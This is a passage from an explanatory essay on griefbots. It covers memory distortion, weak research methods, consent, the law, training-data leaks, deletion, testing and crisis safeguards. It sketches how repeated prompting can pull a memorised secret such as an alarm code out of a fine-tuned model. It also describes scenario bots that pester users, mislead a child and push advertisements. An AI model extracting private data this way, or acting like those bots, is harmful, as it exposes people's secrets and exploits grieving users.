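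2. All of them come through the same interface in the same voice, so the user can't easily tell them apart. Ward calls this boundary conflation.
3. The statements that the user recognises as true make the others more believable.
4. Users are badly placed to resist. People overestimate the accuracy of language models, they tend to think a source that answers them is more capable than one that doesn't, and grief can impair their judgement.
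5. Some inventions therefore enter the user's memory of the person, where they can add to, reshape or even replace what was there.
6. The user's idea of the person then comes partly from the software. Ward considers this an epistemic harm, meaning a harm to what someone knows.

Ward compares talking to the copy to reading a biography of an author you know well. You recognise much of it, so you believe the rest, and if the biographer made some of that up, you can't tell from the text which parts.

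With a prompted griefbot, the third step is even less reliable than the comparison suggests, because the facts the user recognises are often ones she typed in. The software can get those right by repeating her notes, so they are no evidence that it is right about anything else.

Ward concedes that memory is always partly reconstruction, and that a sibling's version of events or an imagined conversation can also change how someone remembers a parent. *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, written by a memory scientist for Scientific American, likewise argues, without discussing AI, that if all memories can be flawed, memories of the dead can be too. Ward claims that griefbots add a distinctive risk because the user didn't write the distortion and can't readily check it. The woman with the stern father chose what to forget, so on Ward's account her case is less clear than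 that of the woman with the scarf.

The philosopher Pii Telakivi is more hopeful about conversational AI. She regards systems such as HereAfter AI and the companion app Replika as "quasi-social partners" in shared remembering, though she also discusses the risks. A good partner might help Carol recall things she would otherwise lose, and one of Li and Lan's participants felt that talking to her grandmother's bot had deepened memories that used to be vague. But if a brother describes a windy day, Carol can ask whether he was there, which she can't usefully ask a bot.

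Some users want only a feeling of closeness, not information. Ward argues that this doesn't protect them, because anyone who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought. This seems too strong. Another woman in Li and Lan's study felt that her grandmother's bot had forgiven her for once thinking that death might be a relief for the old woman. She said she knew it wasn't real but felt better anyway. It is too early to know whether she will still distinguish the bot's forgiveness from her grandmother's in five years.

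Experiments in other settings support the fifth step of the argument. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime, then had them answer questions, five of them misleading. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered a survey. A week later, the chatbot group had the same number of false memories, and their confidence in them was still higher than the control group's. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes a later experiment on chatbots that slip small falsehoods into a conversation, which is closer to what a griefbot does by accident.

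In both cases, the researchers tried to mislead people about something they had just learned. Carol knew Len for decades, so she should be harder to mislead about his character, though perhaps not about one afternoon in 1994. The researchers could also check each answer against the video, but there is no video of Len's life.

A more faithful model won't necessarily reduce the risk. Li and Lan found that obvious mistakes broke the spell and made users step back, so a model with fewer mistakes gives them fewer such reminders. With invented figures, the effect could look like this:

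| | Crude griefbot | More faithful griefbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New claims about Len that Carol can't check | 40 | 40 |
| Share of these that are false | 70% | 40% |
| Share of the false claims that she comes to believe | 20% | 70% |
| False beliefs about Len | 5.6 | 11.2 |

The faithful model makes far fewer errors than the crude one, but it leaves Carol with twice as many false beliefs because she trusts it more. With some other figures, it would leave her with fewer false beliefs than the crude model.

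Ward holds that whether a griefbot distorts memory depends on its design. The early bots that replied only with sentences the dead person had written couldn't have invented the scarf, though they could still quote a sentence out of context. A system that uses retrieval could mark which parts of a reply come from real messages, and Li and Lan want designers to consider how to mark new "memories". But a label may not be enough, because the people who said "grandma" to a narrator had just read a clear statement of what they were talking to.

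### How researchers measure harm

Most of the evidence on whether griefbots hurt people comes from interviews, many with people who have never used one. A participant in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* expected to find a griefbot ridiculous if it differed greatly from their memories. Li and Lan's users regularly encountered such differences but mostly corrected the bot and kept talking, so people's expected reactions are a poor guide to their behavior.

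Other methods have similar limits. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* uses three invented scenarios to work out what could go wrong, which can identify a danger but not show how common it is. *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning* (Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos, 2026) interviews potential users but relies on press reports for real ones, and journalists tend to choose striking cases. *Ethical dilemmas and the reconstruction of subjectivity in digital mourning* asked relatives of cancer patients who had died about their willingness to use the technology, not about its effect on their grief.

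Interviews with experienced users can miss the people who were hurt most. Li and Lan required at least a month of use, so someone who gave up after a cruel reply in the first week couldn't take part. They recruited on social media where people discuss digital mourning, which probably favoured enthusiasts. They also asked whether the AI had "subtly influenced" people's memories, and that question can make someone doubt a memory for the first time.

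Grief researchers have better instruments. *Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Bereavement* lists several questionnaires, including the Texas Revised Inventory of Grief and the PG-13, which measures prolonged grief (severe grief that doesn't ease with time). It also notes that some studies of treatments for bereaved people didn't measure grief directly. Neither Manning and colleagues nor Li and Lan used a grief scale, followed up with participants later, or included mourners without a griefbot.

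That last comparison matters because grief usually eases without a griefbot. Suppose Carol and 99 other mourners average 40 on a grief scale, where higher is worse, and 32 after six months of using a griefbot. If similar mourners without one went from 40 to 28 in the same period, the bots may have slowed their users' recovery even though their scores improved.

Trials of online therapy show that better studies are possible. *Feasibility, acceptability and potential effects of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy* followed 14 Swedish adults with probable prolonged grief disorder through eight weeks of treatment and assessed them again four months later. Their symptoms fell, but the study had no comparison group. In *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement*, Welzel, Pabst and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 177 people aged 60 or over with symptoms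 of prolonged grief to a self-help programme or an active control group, which also received something.

A similar trial could compare mourners who are given a griefbot with mourners who aren't. Comparing a faithful Len with a softened one would be harder, because an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers insult grieving people on purpose. Researchers might have to study the bots that mourners build for themselves, and mourners who choose a harsh bot may already differ from those who choose a gentler one.

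Professionals disagree about whether griefbots help. Supporters think a griefbot could ease the change from a relationship with a living person to an inner sense of them, especially in the first months. SevenPonds' *Will AI “Deadbots” Change How We Grieve?* quotes the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who thinks the opposite: "in holding on, we can't make them part of ourselves." *Non-death loss and GenAI* weighs wider access to support from chatbots against the danger of emotional dependence. Li and Lan suggest that clinicians watch for users who avoid the reality of the death, depend on the bot emotionally or can't disengage from it.

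Turkle's objection applies to both versions of Len. Carol could keep going back to the softened one for praise, or to the faithful one to win an argument that her father never let her win. One Colorado participant feared something similar for her brother, who months after a woman's death was still asking how she could have done this to him. The participant thought he might become addicted to questioning the ghost, because "no answer would ever be enough".

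## Whose consent is needed and who should oversee the model

Len never agreed to have a chatbot trained on his text messages. Carol has the messages and can fine-tune a model on them without asking anyone, although they mention her brother, her former husband and several of Len's friends. At least four groups have a stake in whether she does: the writer, the other people in the archive, the people who will talk to the model, and the heirs. Carol belongs to the last three, so she can easily treat her own consent as everyone's.

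### The writer

Daniel Dennett consented about as fully as anyone has to having a model fine-tuned on his writing. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) explain in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica* that he supplied the texts himself and that they shared sample outputs only with his explicit permission. They also planned to have him rate the model's answers alongside independent experts. He had good reason to want this control, because when the researchers asked one version the same question about conscious machines four times, two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. They also worried that the model would credit Dennett with the opinions of philosophers he had only described.

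Roman Mazurenko had no such control, because Eugenia Kuyda built his bot from his text messages after he died in an accident. He could neither choose the messages nor object to a reply. Unlike Dennett's books, the messages were meant for particular friends rather than strangers. Kuyda's early bot at least repeated sentences he had written, but a fine-tuned model writes new ones. Spitale and Germani point out that someone might be happy for relatives to read their diary but not for an AI to make new statements from it in their name.

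Even a living writer who agrees may not know what she is agreeing to. Ruth might approve a model of herself because she likes the idea of it signing off with "Onwards". She doesn't think she treats women unfairly, so she can't knowingly agree to a model that steers them towards office work. She is also unlikely to foresee that her evening worries about silent clients could turn up in a message to her daughter. A warning that the model "may reproduce biases" wouldn't help much, because she would assume her own emails contained none.

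It would help to ask Ruth for consent twice, first to the training and a private test, and then, after she has seen the results, to particular uses. Someone other than the builder could show her how the fine-tuned model and the base model each reply to two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The tester would also have to explain what was wrong, since Ruth thinks £96 is the right price. She could then refuse, accept the model as it is, or ask the builder to correct the tax but keep the bluntness. Her second agreement would cover who may talk to the model, on which subjects, and what happens to it when she dies.

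A dead writer can't take the second step. The closest substitute is an instruction the writer left, such as "If it's cruel to my children, delete it", and a person with the authority to carry it out.

### The other people in the archive

One writer's message archive can include many people whom that writer's consent doesn't cover. The archive behind the Personal Imitation Game held 434,085 messages, and the imitated author had sent only 38.9% of them. The other 265,000 or so came from friends, relatives, colleagues and former partners. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that the 2,949 people in the archive had not explicitly consented.

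Only the lead author saw the raw messages, and he replaced each sender's name with a code before the system used the messages. A researcher watched every live game and could stop it if the model revealed something private, which didn't happen. Afterwards the team destroyed the processed messages. The team also counts "retrieval without training" as a safeguard, but a builder who fine-tunes a model can't rely on it.

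Fine-tuning on paired messages can expose the secrets of the writer's friends. The penalty usually covers only the writer's replies, but those replies repeat what friends have said. If a friend tells Ruth that he has stopped drinking and she answers, "How many weeks sober is it now?", her reply contains his secret, and training makes the model more likely to write it.

In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages, which caused a dispute over consent. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, critics were mainly concerned about the people messaging the user, who get no notice and can't opt out. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity explains the complaint. People share information under the norms of one setting, and that doesn't give anyone permission to move it into another.

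Wellyanto and colleagues want messaging platforms to notify the other person, let them refuse consent for a particular conversation, and let them withdraw it later. This could work for new messages, but it comes too late for a ten-year archive, since some of the people in it will have died or changed their numbers. Carol can't realistically contact everyone who ever texted her father. She can ask the few people whose secrets he discussed, and leave out messages about anyone she can't reach.

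### The people who will talk to the model

Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly makes a chatbot of himself for his adult children and pays a company in advance to run it for twenty years. A few days after the funeral, Rebecca and Simon each receive an email inviting them to talk to it. Simon ignores his and gets many reminders, some of them written by the bot. Rebecca finds the bot comforting at first, but the daily conversations wear her out. She asks the company to switch it off, and the company refuses because its contract is with Henry.

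In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who study AI ethics at the University of Cambridge, imagine a man named Henry who agrees to have a bot imitate him without the consent of his children, Rebecca and Simon. The researchers therefore propose a principle of mutual consent, under which a service needs agreement from both the person the bot imitates and the people who will use it. A company would have to ask Rebecca and Simon before the first contact and let them leave at any time.

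In another of their scenarios, consent isn't enough. Anna is dying, and she and her husband agree to make a bot of her for their eight-year-old son, Sam. She trains it and adjusts its answers. After her death, it corrects Sam when he talks about her in the past tense, and later it describes an in-person meeting with him. The researchers would restrict such services to adults, because nobody can show that they are safe for children.

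In the third scenario, Bianca uploads her grandmother Laura's messages to a free service, which makes a bot that copies Laura's dialect and even her usual typing errors. Then, while Bianca is cooking Laura's carbonara, the bot advises her to order one from a delivery company. The advertisement is more offensive because the imitation is excellent. Bianca wants to say goodbye to the bot properly but finds that she can delete only her account, not the bot.

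Mutual consent should also cover the person's flaws. Simon might agree to hear from his father but not to hear what his father thought of his marriage. Spitale and Germani mention a worse case, in which a survivor of domestic abuse unexpectedly meets a bot of the abuser. Before the first conversation, users should know whether the builder has made the bot gentler than the person, and what kinds of harsh replies it gave in testing.

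Different users may also need different models. In NYU Tandon's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine*, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich argues for separate versions of a griefbot, so that information doesn't leak from one user to another. Carol could train one LoRA adapter on Len's messages to her and another on his messages to her brother, but each would have less training data.

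### The heirs

*Governing ghostbots* (Harbinja, Edwards and McVey, 2023) compares two ways the law could treat a dead person's data. If the data is property, the heirs inherit it and can build a bot, license one, or stop anyone else from making one. If control over data is a right that continues after death, people can decide for themselves, while they are alive, what happens to it. The second approach is hard to enforce, because the heir who wants the bot may also be the executor of the will.

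They propose a "do not bot me" clause, which a person could put in a will or in a platform's settings for what happens to an account after death. A searchable register would list these requests, and companies would have to check it before building a bot. A company that ignored a refusal could face civil or even criminal penalties, unless there was a strong public interest in making the bot.

The proposal has practical problems, several of which Harbinja and colleagues point out. People say they care about their data after death but rarely use the tools that would protect it. Courts generally don't enforce personal wishes in wills, such as a wish for cremation. Platforms also have no shared electronic system for recognising foreign death certificates. The novelist Terry Pratchett's wishes could be carried out without one because his unfinished work was on a hard disk, which a steamroller crushed.

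To deal with flaws, a useful register would also need to let people attach conditions to their consent. Ruth might allow a model of her business emails but not her diary, or allow a model only if someone has tested it for prejudice.

Heirs also have interests. Harbinja and colleagues imagine that a friend builds a bot from a dead person's public Facebook posts and the bot says the surviving spouse was unfaithful. They also ask who controls "new facts" that software infers from old messages, such as how often someone mentioned a former partner. An inherited prejudice could raise the same question. Ruth may never have stated hers, but a model that repeats it to every applicant makes it visible, and her children may have to answer for it.

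Requiring the heirs' permission can protect the dead from strangers, but not from the heirs themselves. When fans made an unauthorised avatar of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, his parents objected that it "exposed scars". In 2025, the family of Chris Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage incident, made an AI video in which his likeness spoke forgivingly to the man who shot him, and an Arizona court allowed it at the sentencing. Pelkey may well have been that forgiving, but his family could equally have made the likeness sound bitter.

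### What the law covers

New York has one of the most detailed laws on replicas of the dead, but it hardly applies to a chatbot that only writes. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) defines a digital replica as a highly realistic computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". According to the law firm MSK, the amendments took effect on 11 December 2025. The replica rules protect only people who acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. Anyone who knowingly uses an unauthorised replica in a recording or live musical performance owes the heirs $2,000 or their losses, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use. The amendments removed a provision that let users avoid liability by including a clear disclaimer.

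A separate part of the same law requires consent before anyone uses a dead person's commercially valuable name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products or advertising. A company that sold a chatbot under a famous New York novelist's name might therefore need her heirs' permission to use the name, but the list doesn't include her prose style. Neither part of the law is likely to protect Ruth and Len, a builder and a joiner whose names had no commercial value.

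California approved *Assembly Bill No. 1836* in September 2024. The law covers replicas of a dead personality's voice or likeness in audiovisual works and sound recordings, with liability of at least $10,000, as Wolff explains in *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*. Other laws and proposals differ in whom they protect, but most also focus on voice and image.

| Rule | Version | What it covers | Writing style? |
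| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 50-f | In force since December 2025 | Voice and visual likeness of dead performers | No |
| California AB 1836 | Approved in September 2024 | Voice and likeness of dead personalities | No |
| US federal NO FAKES bill | As introduced in April 2025 | Voice and visual likeness of anyone, including after death | No |
| Danish copyright amendment | As proposed in 2025 | Realistic imitations of anyone's appearance or voice, until 50 years after death | Apparently not |
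| EU AI Act | Adopted in 2024 | Telling users that they are talking to an AI, and labelling deepfakes | Text chatbots must be disclosed, but nobody gains a right over their style |
| Chinese rules on human-like AI services | Draft of December 2025 | Services that imitate human personality and communication style for emotional interaction | Yes, but as a safety rule for users |

The AI Act requires that users be told they are talking to an AI, even if the chatbot is text-only, unless this is obvious to them. But its definition of a deepfake covers only images, audio and video. Harbinja and colleagues, who studied the 2021 proposal for the Act, doubted that labels would do much about emotional dependence or abusive messages. Carol already knows that her bot is an AI, and she couldn't tell from a label whether a remark about her divorce reflects anything Len thought.

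The Chinese draft addresses griefbots more directly. It would stop companies from offering elderly users a simulation of a relative and require a person to take over the conversation when a user talks about suicide. The final rules may differ, but these measures protect the user and give the imitated person no say.

Data protection law is more useful for a text-only bot, because it covers the messages its style came from. The GDPR, the main European law, doesn't protect the dead but lets each country add its own rules. In Italy, heirs might be able to demand that a company erase a bot or some of its data. In the UK, according to Harbinja and colleagues, relatives would have no remedy under privacy, data protection or defamation law, even if the bot produced damaging falsehoods about the dead person. China's 2021 data protection law lets close relatives see, correct and delete a dead person's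 information, unless that person arranged otherwise.

Living people in the archive keep their own rights against a company. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it may not apply to Carol at home, but Wellyanto and colleagues stress that this exemption isn't permission. They also suggest a takedown procedure for unauthorised clones, modelled on the one for copyright. It could cover text as well as voice and image.

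If a bot makes racist remarks "from the grave", existing laws on hate speech, equality and defamation of the living could apply. Harbinja and colleagues think such remarks might hurt more from a beloved grandparent than from a stranger on the internet. For the same reason, Len's grandson may never report them.

### How private text leaks

Ruth once emailed a locksmith, "The alarm code is 4719." Before fine-tuning, a model asked to complete that sentence might give this code a probability of 1 in 10,000. Training usually passes over the same emails several times, and each pass raises the probability of the words Ruth wrote. If it reaches 2%, someone who tries the prompt 100 times has a good chance of seeing the code at least once:

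1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Someone can find the code without knowing it in advance. In 1,000 attempts, 4719 would appear about 20 times, while most other codes would appear once or not at all. Obvious guesses such as 1234 might also be common, but the base model would produce those often too, so comparing the two models' answers shows which code came from Ruth.

Researchers have extracted names, phone numbers and long passages of training text from general language models. The risk tends to be higher for larger models, for text that appears repeatedly in the training data, and for prompts that contain the words just before the secret. A personal model trained in several passes over a small private archive therefore needs particular care, though quoting published books does little harm. Strasser and colleagues used four passes for the Dennett model and thought it unlikely to quote its sources, but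 they suspected that fewer passes would reduce overfitting.

Private information can also leak without any exact quotation. A model trained on Len's messages might reveal Carol's debts in new words when his grandson uses it, and a filter that looks for copied sentences would miss this. Removing names doesn't prevent it, because the family will recognise "the one who left the police". Retrieval can leak as well, but the software can at least check who is asking before it searches.

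### What deletion means for an adapter

An adapter is easy to delete if it is still a separate file. The personal model computes Wx + BAx, so if the builder erases every copy of A and B, only the unchanged base model remains. But builders sometimes merge the two to make the model run faster, and save

W′ = W + BA

as a single table. Erasing the original adapter file then has no effect on the merged model, which the builder must delete too.

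Shared adapters make it harder to remove one person's influence from a model. In Omi and colleagues' chess system, all the players shared one set of adapters, and each had only a short list of numbers of their own. Deleting one player's numbers would stop the system from imitating that player directly, but the player's games would still have influenced the shared adapters. A griefbot company that used this method couldn't fully remove Len by closing Carol's account.

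It is also hard to remove one person from a model after training. Carol's brother might ask her to take out everything about him, but each training step can change nearly all the numbers in A and B, so no particular part of the file holds the messages that mention him. The reliable method is to delete those messages and train a new adapter from the original base, which is practical for one person's model. Other methods make a model unlearn selected text without retraining, but a model that stops answering direct questions about the brother may still reveal something when a user asks differently.

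Deleting his messages from a retrieval database is much simpler, because the software can't find them once they are deleted. This is a good reason to keep private facts in the database and out of the training data. Carol would still have to deal with backups, downloaded copies and any later model trained on the bot's conversations.

### Testing before anyone uses it

Carol shouldn't be the only tester of her model, because she may share some of Len's prejudices and she wants the project to succeed. A company could employ an independent tester. A family could ask a relative who didn't build the model, preferably one who remembers Len differently than Carol does.

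Casual conversation isn't enough to find a rare flaw. If 1% of the model's replies are cruel, the tester needs to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, if the model sends Carol 40 replies a day, about 12 a month will be cruel. The tester should also choose situations in which a known flaw would show. For Ruth, these would include prices with tax, matched applications from men and women, and clients who haven't replied.

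Testers should put the same questions to the base model and to a model fine-tuned on someone else's writing, at the temperature setting users will get. They should repeat the tests whenever the company changes the base model, because a new one might bring out a habit that the old one suppressed.

The results then go to the writer, if she is alive, and to the people who will use the model. The results should describe what the model does without diagnosing the writer. If the model often writes as if silence means the worst, Ruth's daughter may need to know that, but it is poor evidence that Ruth was depressed.

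### Records and labels

If Carol removes most of Len's harsh messages, her nephew should be able to find out that she did. Otherwise he may take the gentle model as proof that his grandfather was gentle. But a complete record of the deleted messages would preserve what she wanted to keep private. A short log would be a reasonable compromise because it would show how much she edited without repeating the insults. It could read: "Removed 432 of 480 messages with harsh remarks and 360 of 720 others. Carol, March 2026."

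The log should also include changes to the model, such as an instruction to be kind or a filter that blocks swearing. With a prompted griefbot, Carol could just keep the description she typed and its date.

Individual replies are harder to label when they come from a fine-tuned model, because the model doesn't record which messages influenced which sentence. Software could search the archive after each reply, mark any sentence Len really wrote with its date, and label everything else with something like "new text". This would help guard against the invented memories that Ward calls mnemonic distortion, though users may stop noticing a label that appears on almost every line.

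Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want companies to consult psychologists and warn users about specific risks before they begin, much as films warn viewers with epilepsy about flashing lights. These steps would be in addition to telling users that they are talking to an AI.

### Help in a crisis

A griefbot could be dangerous for someone who wants to die, because it can make the person they miss seem to be waiting for them. Anna's bot told her son that they would soon meet, and a suicidal adult could hear the same sentence as an invitation to die. The personal model shouldn't handle such a conversation alone, because Milano and Marocco's examples suggest that fine-tuning can remove a chatbot's usual advice to seek help.

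A separate program should therefore check both the user's messages and the bot's replies. If it detects a crisis, the service should stop speaking as the dead person, tell the user it has done so, and put them in touch with human help. Wellyanto and colleagues likewise think other limits on digital twins need independent controls, because users can get around instructions in a prompt. New York and California passed laws in 2025 that require companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. These laws probably cover many commercial griefbots.

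### Retiring the model

Rebecca needed the company that ran Henry's bot to let her stop hearing from it and to shut it down for everyone. Every user should be able to stop hearing from a bot immediately and without giving a reason. But shutting it down affects more people, and if Simon had loved the bot, deleting it at his sister's request would have been unfair to him.

A contract could settle this in advance by naming a person who can close the bot after hearing from the others. Henry could still pay for twenty years, but he would be buying the option to use the service, and the company wouldn't have to keep it running against his children's wishes. Tech Policy Press' *Will Generative Ghosts Help or Haunt?* also discusses the need for a kill switch, which would let someone stop a harmful bot at once while the family decides what to do.

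Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska suggest that companies also retire bots automatically after a long period without use, as Google does with accounts inactive for at least two years. They want the retirement to be respectful, and Hollanek told the University of Cambridge that it might be a digital funeral. The philosopher Patrick Stokes, whom Harbinja and colleagues cite, argues that we have an obligation not to delete digital remains, because they let the dead persist in some form. Stokes's argument is stronger for the messages Len wrote than for sentences that software wrote in his name, so a family could retire the bot and keep the real messages.

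### The burden on private mourning

All this may seem too much to ask of someone who misses her father. Nobody needs permission to reread old letters or imagine a conversation at a graveside, and Carol could reasonably resent a stranger who wanted to test her father for prejudice. Cultures also differ in what they accept, and in Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital 'ghosts' of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska says that this makes a universal ethical framework impossible here.

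The objection holds for a model that only Carol uses. Nobody could enforce detailed rules on her laptop without spying on her, and trying to would probably do more harm than the bot. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also think that a ban on bots made without the dead person's consent is unworkable, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent. They would instead have the software show the builder, here Carol, questions such as whether the dead person ever talked about how to be remembered.

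This defence is weaker for companies, which can afford to test their products and make money from grieving people. They should carry most of the duties: checking a register, testing and labelling the model, offering crisis help and providing a working off switch. Mourners can't easily do this work themselves.

Carol's duties grow as more people use her model. While she is the only one using it, she should keep it secure and keep other people's secrets out of it. If she adds it to the family group chat, where her nephew can ask it about his mother, she should ask the rest of the family first.
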